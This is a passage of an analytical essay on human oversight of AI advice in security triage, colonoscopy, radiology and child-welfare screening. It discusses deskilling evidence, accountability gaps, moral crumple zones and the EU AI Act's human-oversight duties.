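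They base this on a cycle described by the management scholars Nonaka and Takeuchi. People pick up tacit knowledge by working alongside others, put some of it into words, combine it with other written knowledge, and absorb the result through practice. Researchers in earlier SOC studies followed the same cycle by working as analysts, as did the two doctoral students in the companion study, who handled alerts for a month before taking on other duties. The researchers' own method suggests that routine work is a good way to learn what SOC analysts know, which is a reason to be careful about taking that work away from people who are supposed to become experts.

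An agent could also learn an analyst's mistakes, and Albanese and colleagues warn that it might reinforce or amplify analysts' biases. One university analyst's rule was that everything under the university's own web address is harmless. An agent that learned this rule would apply it to every ticket. A human apprentice might learn it too, but could notice an exception and ask about it, and would not spread the rule to the whole team overnight.

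Researchers have suggested measuring whether an agent is learning by counting how many exchanges an analyst needs to get useful information from it. But the count could fall either because the agent has improved or because the analyst has become easier to satisfy. Teams should therefore also test analysts on cases with known answers, both with and without the agent.

Junior analysts could also help teach the agent. On some tickets, a junior could record a verdict and reasons before seeing the agent's, and a senior analyst could review both. This would take longer than accepting the agent's draft, but the junior would get practice and feedback, and the agent would be corrected by people whose first opinion it had not influenced.

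## How AI advice affects accuracy and skill in medicine and public services

A person who checks an AI system's advice can correct its mistakes, but can also overrule it when it is right. Whether checking improves accuracy depends on how often each happens. The evidence on this is better in medicine than in security, because a biopsy or a later scan often shows whether the advice was right. Medical researchers have also begun to measure whether doctors who use AI get worse at working without it.

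### When a person improves on the system

Let a be the system's accuracy, the share of cases it gets right on its own. Let r be the chance that the final answer is right when the system is right, and w the chance that the final answer is right when the system is wrong. The joint accuracy of the person and the system is then

ar + (1 − a)w.

The person improves on the system only if this is greater than a, which is the same as

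(1 − a)w > a(1 − r).

The left side is the share of all cases in which the person corrects a wrong answer, and the right side is the share in which the person changes a right answer to a wrong one.

Suppose a radiologist corrects half of a system's errors (w = 0.5) and changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones (r = 0.97). A system with 90% accuracy makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. The radiologist corrects 50 of them but introduces 27 new errors, so joint accuracy is 92.3%. A system with 99% accuracy makes only 10 errors. The radiologist corrects 5 but introduces about 30, so joint accuracy is 96.5%. The radiologist therefore raises accuracy by 2.3 percentage points with the first system and lowers it by about 2.5 with the second.

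If the radiologist corrects half of the second system's errors, they must wrongly overrule fewer than 5 of its 990 right answers, or about 1 in 200, to improve on its accuracy. For the first system, the limit is 50 in 900, or 1 in 18. When a decision has only two possible answers, a person improves on the system only if they are more than 9 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one when a = 0.90, and more than 99 times as likely when a = 0.99. People therefore have to overrule more selectively as systems improve, which may be hard because the remaining errors could well be on cases that people also find difficult.

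Patients are still better off with the second system, because accuracy is 96.5% rather than 92.3%. A hospital that switched to it would get better results and might not notice that its radiologists were now reducing accuracy.

In Bono's phishing trial, analysts reviewing malicious emails confirmed 88% of the AI agent's correct verdicts (r = 0.88) and caught 54% of the emails it had wrongly cleared (w = 0.54). With these rough values, analysts improve on the agent only if it finds less than about 82% of malicious emails by itself. If the agent found 90%, adding analysts would lower the total to about 85%.

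The formula weights all errors equally. Missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy, so a hospital should do the calculation separately for patients with and without the disease. The formula also leaves out checking time, which the earlier inequality about delegation covers.

### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference, measured as Hedges' g, was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g divides the gap between two groups' average scores by the spread of individual scores and corrects for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.23 puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the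 better party's scores.

The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, and combinations did significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. Combinations did better than either people or the AI alone where people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was more accurate. This is roughly what the formula predicts, because a more accurate system leaves people fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly overrule.

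Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers. The agents screened 15,495 records and kept 420 papers, which supplied 1,955 comparisons. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), similar to the earlier result (g = 0.64). But in the 171 comparisons where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

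If a doctor scores 75% alone and 82% with help from an AI that scores 90% alone, the AI has helped the doctor but would have done better without them. A hospital that is not allowed to let AI decide alone will care mostly about the doctor's improvement. A hospital considering automation also needs to know the AI's score alone, which fewer than one in ten of the comparisons in *AutoAnalysis* included.

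The second comparison is also a little unfair to combinations, because it uses whichever party scored higher in the same experiment, and some of that lead will be luck. A hospital can't choose between a doctor and an AI system this way, since it has to decide before it sees the scores.

Results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any single hospital. Gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave explanations. Combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of the task also did better on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues regard these patterns as hypotheses, because the experiments differed in many other ways. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work, which they call a sanity check. Crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants, so experiments that recruit them may understate what professionals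 gain.

### Looking for polyps with AI

Colonoscopy is one of the best-studied settings for AI in medicine. A doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of how well a doctor searches is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems for colonoscopy draw boxes around suspicious spots on the live video.

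*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises an analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. The difference was smaller for advanced growths, at 12.7% against 11.5%. An American guideline panel declined to recommend for or against the technology in 2025, because it is very uncertain whether finding more adenomas this way prevents cancers or deaths. Results in ordinary practice have been less impressive than in the trials. Zhou's hospital tried one system for three months, found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with it and 41.8% without, and stopped using it.

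Experience may explain part of the disagreement. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% when the AI was on. Among the six experienced doctors, it went from 28.3% to 26.7%, a change that may be due to chance. Both groups searched for longer with the AI on, which may account for some of the less experienced doctors' gain. The doctors also estimated the size of each polyp themselves, so their hopes for a particular result could have biased the measurements.

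A doctor can easily reject a box on the screen by looking at the spot again, so r is probably high in colonoscopy. When the AI misses a polyp, w depends on whether the doctor is still searching the rest of the picture. Zhou cites an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when the AI was on. The doctors may have looked more efficiently, or they may have started to wait for boxes to appear.

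### How professionals handle advice they cannot inspect

Doctors can use an AI system's result without knowing how the system reached it, but they find this harder when the result conflicts with their own diagnosis. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. One department used AI to look for breast cancer, one to look for lung cancer, and one to estimate how mature children's bones were. In all three, the AI's results often differed from the radiologists' first judgement and came without reasons, and the radiologists became less certain.

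Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly took the AI's results into account in their final judgement. They worked out how the AI's claim related to their own, which Lebovitz and colleagues call interrogation practices. The other two departments looked at the results but did not incorporate them. Doctors who don't incorporate an AI's results are exactly as accurate as they would be alone, however good the system is. The study was an ethnography of how radiologists worked, so it is good evidence of these differences but does not establish that interrogation led to better diagnoses.

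In *How AI Helps to Compile Human Intelligence*, Pieper and Gleasure (2025) found a different division of work at a German radiology practice with 17 sites. They conducted 24 interviews about a Siemens system that marks five common findings on chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs. Radiologists used it as a second look, mainly for small nodules they might miss late in the day. One radiologist thought it marked something harmless as much as 80% of the time, but she felt obliged to look because the marks appeared automatically.

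Internists and surgeons at the affiliated hospitals used the system for more kinds of finding, especially at night when no radiologist was available. They tolerated its errors better than the radiologists did, since they were used to weighing conflicting opinions. The developers had tuned it to miss fewer findings, even if that meant more false alarms, so it usually led doctors to look again or order another test. Doctors may not stay this cautious. One radiologist worried that doctors on duty would check only what the AI showed them, and Pieper and Gleasure report that doctors outside radiology became less critical as the system improved.

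The timing of the advice probably also matters. Two trainee radiologists at the German practice looked at the AI's result after writing their own diagnosis, and felt more secure when the two agreed. In *Distributed Cognition and Human-AI Delegation in Knowledge Work*, S. G. and Lyytinen report early findings from 15 months in an American department with 250 radiologists, where alerts could appear before the radiologist read the scan. "The AI flashes at my face, and then I start the scan biased already," one radiologist said. Agreement with the AI is an independent check only if the doctor has already written down a diagnosis, and the same limit applies to the security analysts who read the AI system's draft first. Writing the diagnosis first has a drawback, however, because an alert that moves an urgent scan to the front of the queue is useful only if someone acts on it before reading the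 scan.

### A child-welfare hotline with faulty scores

A software fault at a public agency allowed researchers to study how people respond to wrong advice in real decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-protection hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the agency should investigate. They see a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from county records. For a time, the software calculated some of these scores incorrectly. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores correctly and compared them with the staff's decisions.

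The staff took the tool into account, since their decisions changed after it arrived. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This means they could tell, at least to some extent, when to override it. The result is more encouraging than that of Bono's trial, where wrong "harmless" verdicts misled many analysts.

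However, Bono chose false verdicts with explanations that fitted the emails, whereas a miscalculated score could conflict with what the hotline staff already knew. They had heard the caller's allegations and could probably see some of the family's history. Staff would find it harder to notice an error if the model had correctly calculated a score from a misleading pattern in the records, because the records would then seem to support the score.

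De-Arteaga and colleagues also counted a score as wrong when it differed from the one the model should have displayed, but a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child. To apply the formula, we would need to know which decisions were right, and nobody can observe what an investigation would have found in a family that the agency did not investigate. The study is strong evidence that people can notice a faulty score, but it cannot show whether the staff and the model together were more accurate than a properly working model alone.

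### Whether doctors lose skill

Doctors may become worse at working without AI, even if it helps while they use it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. As part of a randomised trial, the clinics then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic to give doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

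Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days when they worked without it, they found them in 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI and clinical reasoning, identifies no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

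The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison clinics working without AI over the same months. The clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including AI-assisted ones, up from 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España, suggests that doctors with nearly twice the work may have been rushed or tired. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. That could also have changed which patients they saw. Zhou adds that the study has no data on how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how many adenomas they find.

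The drop also varied by doctor and clinic. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. It fell most at the clinics that started with the highest rates, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the growths they missed may have been mostly early ones, though the study is too small to rule out more serious harm.

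On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, though the difference may be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues conclude that if AI makes doctors worse on the days without it, randomised trials that use those days for comparison will exaggerate its benefit. Zhou replies that we would have to check whether the doctors in each trial had already used AI. An increase in workload could also have lowered detection on both kinds of day, so the 25.3% does not help decide between the explanations.

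"Deskilling" may be the wrong word, because the doctors seem more likely to have searched less attentively than to have lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves, citing an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected help from AI. They also argue that other changes over time are unlikely to explain their result, because such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. The same argument is a reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill in that time.

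In the letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and focus more on the rest, such as inspecting folds of the bowel that are hard to see on camera. They argue that this is harmless if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails. They say the Polish study shows reallocation already happening, but the study did not measure what doctors focused on. In a reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

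Pedersen and colleagues' Norwegian trial is the most useful follow-up so far, though Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies. The share of examinations in which less experienced doctors found larger polyps rose from 31.9% at the start to 36.3% after the AI was removed, but this increase almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. The experienced doctors' rate fell from 28.3% to 27.2%. Neither change was statistically significant, so the trial found no lasting gain or loss of skill.

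The experienced doctors' result is still compatible with a fall to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, in one case only 14. They had also had more practice at colonoscopy by then, and ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, summarised by Pedersen and colleagues, doctors' detection without AI also did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, treats the result as reassuring, but over three years doctors had even more time to improve for other reasons.

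The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If the habit of using AI makes doctors search less attentively, detection would fall on days without it and recover once they stopped using it altogether. The Polish result would then matter more to a hospital whose system occasionally breaks down. A better trial would randomly assign whole clinics to have AI or not, so that some doctors never used it during the study. Meanwhile, hospitals could follow van de Sande and colleagues' advice to schedule practice without AI and measure performance with and without it separately.

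All of this concerns people who already had the skill, but trainees might never acquire it. Security teams have the same worry about analysts who no longer do routine triage. In the American radiology department, S. G. and Lyytinen saw juniors wait for the AI to confirm a finding, and senior radiologists feared that residents would skip the hard work of learning to recognise patterns. In contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

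One internist at the German practice expected that their successors would never learn to read an X-ray without AI, and thought this would not matter if the AI was good enough and always available. This view is reasonable for skills that doctors need only when the AI is unavailable, but less convincing for skills they need to notice the AI's mistakes.

### Putting expertise into words

Working with AI may also make people's knowledge more explicit. Pieper and Gleasure describe three ways in which the German practice learned from using its system. Internists learned what radiologists look for, because the AI's marks reflected it (propagation). Each group concentrated on what the AI did badly, with radiologists focusing on unusual cases and internists on the patient's wider condition (specialisation). People also understood their own work better because they had to explain it to others (articulation).

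An early version of the system was bad at detecting a pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around a lung, although radiologists find this fairly easy. After long discussions, the radiologists and developers discovered that it was mistaking the tubes used to treat the condition for part of the patient's body. They corrected the system, and false alarms fell. Radiologists probably wouldn't have thought to mention the difference between a tube and the body beforehand. Albanese and colleagues hope to draw out security analysts' unspoken knowledge in a similar way, by having them correct an AI agent.

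The interviews support the claim that doctors had to explain themselves more, but they are weak evidence that the practice as a whole became more intelligent, because Pieper and Gleasure did not measure diagnostic accuracy. Pieper and Gleasure also built their interview questions around a theory of how complex systems develop, which may have encouraged interviewees to describe their experience in stages.

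In *Relational Expertise*, Pakarinen and Huising (2025) draw on many studies of professional work to argue that people generate, apply and recognise expertise through their interactions. They challenge the idea that expertise is something a person has and a machine could take over. In their view, predictions that AI will augment, subordinate or dismantle the professions are all based on this mistaken idea, and an AI system becomes part of the network of interactions that makes someone an expert.

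The case of the tubes fits this account quite well. No one had the relevant knowledge in a usable form until the radiologists and developers talked. Radiologists also often disagree, according to a data scientist on the project, so people had to agree on even the "correct" labels used to train the AI. But once the developers had corrected the system, it could apply what they had learned when no radiologist was in the building at night. Some expertise can therefore be used without repeating the interactions that produced it, at least for a narrow task.

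The colonoscopy studies raise another difficulty for relational theories of expertise, because an individual's part in expertise can decline even if the interactions around it stay the same. An adenoma is present whether or not anyone notices it, and noticing it depends partly on the doctor's eyes and attention. Relational theorists could correctly point out that colleagues taught the doctor what to look for and that a pathologist has to confirm the finding, but the pathologist receives nothing to examine if the doctor misses the growth.

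The reverse can happen too, and tests of individual doctors would not detect it. At the hospitals that work with the German practice, internists would often phone radiologists after reading their reports to discuss the patient, and doctors went over unclear cases at daily meetings. With the AI, internists could often proceed without waiting for a radiologist, and Pieper and Gleasure report a concern that such discussions might become less routine. If the calls stopped, internists would no longer hear the radiologists' reasons, and radiologists would learn less about patients they know mainly from images. A hospital could count these calls before and after it introduces AI, and check how often the earlier calls changed a diagnosis.

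## Who answers for a decision made with an AI system

Suppose an internist on night duty accepts an AI system's finding that a chest X-ray is normal, and sends home a patient with a collapsed lung. The patient asks who is accountable. The internist relied on the system, its developers relied on radiologists to label the training images, and managers had decided that no radiologist would work that night. Since each contributed only part of the decision, each may refer the patient to the others. Or the others may all blame the internist, who probably knew least about how the system worked.

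### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is justly responsible. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts, are free to decide, and have alternatives to choose from. For an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by stating how the machine will behave. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

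A machine that keeps learning changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Some errors are unavoidable because the lift learns by trial and error, and the manufacturer could not have predicted this one.

In another of Matthias's examples, a system looks for lung cancer cells in biopsies from rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. Its programmers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, so it more often diagnoses cancer in healthy people. Matthias thinks the programmers did the best they could and are not responsible for such a false alarm. He considers having a human expert check every diagnosis and take responsibility, but objects that the system was meant for places without an expert.

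Hospitals and security teams mostly have an expert available, but that may not close the gap. Matthias also says that people cannot supervise a machine that has information they lack or works too fast for them. An analyst can inspect the lookups behind a draft, but an internist may see only that the system has marked nothing on the X-ray.

Matthias concludes too quickly that nobody is responsible for an error that nobody could predict. The programmers know that false alarms will happen, and a clinic can decide whether to offer a second test before treatment. Matthias dismisses this statistical knowledge because it does not guarantee that a particular error won't occur, but a driver who speeds past a school is responsible for hitting a child, even though the driver could not have predicted which child or when. His argument is stronger where nobody could have known even what kind of error to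 expect.

Philosophers have since distinguished several things that may be missing after a harm: someone to blame, someone who can explain it to the victim, an official who can explain it to the public, and people who felt obliged to prevent it. A law that made the lift's manufacturer pay without proof of fault would compensate the executive's company but provide none of these.

### The moral crumple zone

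The person nearest to a failure may also get too much of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator with limited control takes the blame for the failure, which protects the technological system.

Elish builds the concept from two accidents that predate current AI. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Part of the reactor's core melted. Managers had earlier ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves. Within two weeks, a newspaper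 headline attributed the accident mainly to human error.

In 2009, Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling. One pilot pulled the nose up and caused a stall. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning sounded again. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

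American news reports on the crash of Air France Flight 447 focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew that the plane's airspeed tubes could ice over and had begun to replace them. Elish argues that the certification rules encouraged this focus on the pilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Nobody certifies how well the pilot and the autopilot work together, so a failed handover is treated as the pilot's error.

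AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter in May 2026 and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. The presiding judge said that the lower court that acquitted them in 2023 had not considered the chain of causes in which the pilots acted. Both companies said they would appeal, according to dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026), so the ruling, which took the families 17 years to get, may not stand.

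Elish chose accidents that fit the concept and quotes headlines without counting them, so her article explains how misplaced blame can arise but not how often it does. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. In the 1980s, a software error caused it to give patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of noticing the error, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are more likely immediately after a well-publicised accident. They also seem more likely where the operator could see that something was wrong. A security analyst would be in that position the morning after an intrusion if their name was on a ticket that listed all the lookups.

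An operator who is blamed too much may still deserve some of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misclassified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver was looking down, and police said she had been streaming a television show. The local police chief suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault. The driver's inattention could be a fault, but it does not explain why Uber relied on a person to watch a car that usually drove itself, a task people are known to do badly.

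### What meaningful human control requires

Regulators often respond to these problems by requiring a person to stay in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what that person would need. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and several governments demanded it without a detailed theory of what it was. Being present is not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on affects the outcome but may not know enough to do anything else.

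They propose two necessary conditions, based on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** We can trace the outcome to at least one person, in its design or use, who understands what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

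The university's AI system did badly on tracking for the tunnel alerts because its verdict could not reflect the fact that students often set up tunnels. The analyst supplied that fact, so the system and the analyst together did better. We can trace the decision to an analyst who read the draft and knew what the lookups might miss. If analysts closed tunnel tickets in batches without reading them, we might have to trace the decision to a manager who had allowed this and understood the risk.

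Neither condition requires a person to approve every step. The Australian bank's software isolated part of its cloud system within minutes, but the bank could still have had meaningful control if the people who set the limits beforehand understood them. A clerk who approves hundreds of results an hour may have much less control.

Both conditions leave difficult choices open. A vendor may want few complaints about false alarms, while a university cares more about missed intruders, so someone has to decide whose reasons the system should track. The "at least one person" required by the tracing condition could be a well-trained junior analyst who understands the system but cannot change it or refuse the workload. That arrangement could still create a moral crumple zone.

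Some philosophers of technology object that demands for human control assume a person brings rational thought, knowledge of the context and moral judgement to a decision. A radiologist with these qualities can also be tired, frightened, biased or out of practice, and working with the AI system may itself weaken the abilities the hospital relies on. The critics add that when a decision emerges from an exchange between a person and a machine, nobody can trace it to either one alone.

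Some prefer to define an agent by its impact. By this definition, an ultrasound machine is an agent when a doctor relies on its images, but not when the doctor ignores them. Something can have an impact by setting goals, sensing, evaluating, acting, designing or regulating. So an AI system that evaluates scans may have more agency than a doctor who sets the goals but simply follows its diagnoses.

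Bono's phishing trial, in which false "harmless" verdicts misled many analysts, supports the point about human weaknesses, but this is a reason to test whether overseers can do the job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already say that someone who cannot respond appropriately, or does not understand what the system can really do, may lack meaningful control. The objection to tracing is weaker, because Bono could measure the effect of a false verdict even though the analyst and the agent both influenced the decision. The size of an impact also doesn't settle who should answer for it, since a faulty thermometer can greatly affect a diagnosis but cannot answer for it.

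### Care for the whole arrangement

Kropp and Renner think responsibility arises in the relations between people, devices and institutions, and they deny that anyone can attribute it to separate actors, human or digital. Their example is Noah, a boy whose case they condensed from two research projects in child psychotherapy. He learned to wash his hands carefully at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and five years later he cannot stop. His therapists offer him a wristband that measures skin conductance and heart rate variability. It gives him a gentle signal when his stress rises, so that he can use techniques from therapy before the compulsion takes over.

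Nobody controls this whole arrangement. The therapists only partly understand how the software processes the data, and there is little comparative data for children. The wristband cannot detect its own malfunctions. Noah's family may learn from its signals which situations are stressful for him, but if he starts to avoid them, his anxiety could get worse.

Kropp and Renner worry that therapists, technicians and families will each assume someone else is taking responsibility. They therefore propose seven guidelines for looking after the network as a whole. These include keeping the design open to revision, continuously validating the data and models, and checking what happens when a research project becomes a product and its data move to a commercial cloud service. They also want users to remain able to make decisions without the technology, just as pilots practise landing without an autopilot.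 Therapists, in their view, should be able to assess a patient with and without the sensor data.

This is good advice for preventing harm, but harm may still happen. Suppose the wristband's thresholds suit adults, so it stays silent for a month and Noah's hands get worse. His parents need someone to explain why, and a court cannot summon a network. Kropp and Renner say they offer no definitive answer on how to organise responsibility. They distinguish responsibility for what people should do from accountability for what has already happened, and their guidelines mostly concern responsibility.

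### Giving people separate duties

Individual people and organizations can have separate duties even when an action is produced jointly. A surgical team operates together, but the hospital can make one nurse responsible for counting the swabs. In Noah's case, the manufacturer could have a duty to test the wristband on children, the hospital to check it after each update, and the therapist to look at its data every week. The parents could then ask each of them whether they had done so.

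Kropp and Renner point out that certain actors authorise the introduction of AI, and that the AI is not one of them. At least some responsibility should then belong to identifiable people or organisations, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody can attribute it to separate actors.

Courts also distinguish between contributing to an event and being responsible for it. The pilots of flight 447 helped cause the crash, but the appeal court placed all the responsibility on the companies. Bir (2026), in *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*, notes that the earlier acquittal was on criminal charges and that civil liability remained. A company can therefore owe compensation for a death without being guilty of a crime.

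Accountability can also weaken while people remain closely involved. *Behind the Paper*, a post introducing a framework for "co-agency", attributes this to blurred roles and boundaries. The framework describes each arrangement by its initiative, the scope of its decisions, its oversight and how it attributes responsibility. If one of the fifteen tunnels turned out to belong to an intruder, the SOC could divide the questions like this:

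| Who answers | For what |
|---|---|
| The analyst | Whether they had reason to connect this tunnel with a student's device |
| The engineer who built the AI system | Whether it could search the right records and showed when a search had failed |
| The head of the SOC | How much time analysts had for each ticket, and whether they could close tickets in batches |
| The model's supplier | Whether an update had changed the verdicts |

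The AI system is not in the table, so nobody can use it to deflect blame in the way Timaite and Castelle fear. The shares of responsibility also don't have to add up to 100%. A manager who allowed 30 seconds per ticket is still responsible when an analyst skips a check, and the analyst may be responsible too.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these duties into law. Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

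- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Because the employer has duties too, the overseer has some protection against becoming a moral crumple zone.

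Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard, because doctors who are warned about it in training can still miss half of the system's errors. Article 14 does not specify what share of errors overseers should catch. To measure the share its doctors catch, a hospital would have to plant errors and count how many they notice.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as assessing eligibility for public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws. The second group probably includes many systems for reading scans. A SOC's triage assistant may not count as high-risk, because the Act does not treat components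 used solely for cybersecurity as safety components of critical infrastructure.

### What a signature shows

In most professions, someone puts their name to a decision. In 2015, Tesla proposed that drivers "sign off" on an automatic lane change by using the turn signal. Elish gives this as an example of a driver keeping the responsibility while the car does the driving. The signal would show that the driver had authorised the change, but not that they had looked in the mirror.

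A signature on a scan report or a closed ticket likewise shows that a person accepted the decision at a particular time. A patient then knows whom to ask, and the signer may be more careful. But the signature doesn't show who judged the case. When one of the university's analysts pasted in nearly the whole draft, the report would have looked the same whether the analyst had checked every lookup or read only the verdict.

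If the SOC also keeps each draft with the final report, a reviewer can see what the analyst changed. If analysts record a verdict before they see the draft, the reviewer can see whether they had formed their own. Timestamps are mostly useful for showing that an analyst didn't check the draft. An analyst who closes a ticket five seconds after the draft appears has not checked six lookups, but one who takes ten minutes may not have checked them either.

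Detailed logs also make the analyst easier to blame, particularly if the software records only the analyst's clicks. The SOC could keep similar records of who set the number of tickets per shift, who approved each change to the standing instructions, and who allowed analysts to close tickets in batches.

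## Whether growing AI autonomy diminishes human agency

AI systems now do work that professionals used to do themselves, so it is natural to suspect that human agency is shrinking. The reasoning resembles subtraction, and we can set it out in five steps:

1. A job contains a fixed number of decisions.
2. AI systems make a growing share of them.
3. People therefore make fewer.
4. People's agency at work consists of the decisions they make.
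5. Growing AI autonomy therefore diminishes human agency.

Timaite and Castelle would reject the conclusion that growing AI autonomy diminishes human agency because they deny that agency is a quantity. The argument is still worth examining, since people's ability to form their own judgements and act on them can plausibly grow or shrink.

### Whether the number of decisions is fixed

People can make more decisions even as AI systems take a larger share of them, if the total number grows enough. Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions a month and the systems' share rises from 20% to 60%. People then make 400 decisions instead of 800. But if the systems also allow the office to take on 2,500 decisions a month, people make 1,000, more than before. Assuming that the total is fixed is similar to what economists call the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of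 work to be done.

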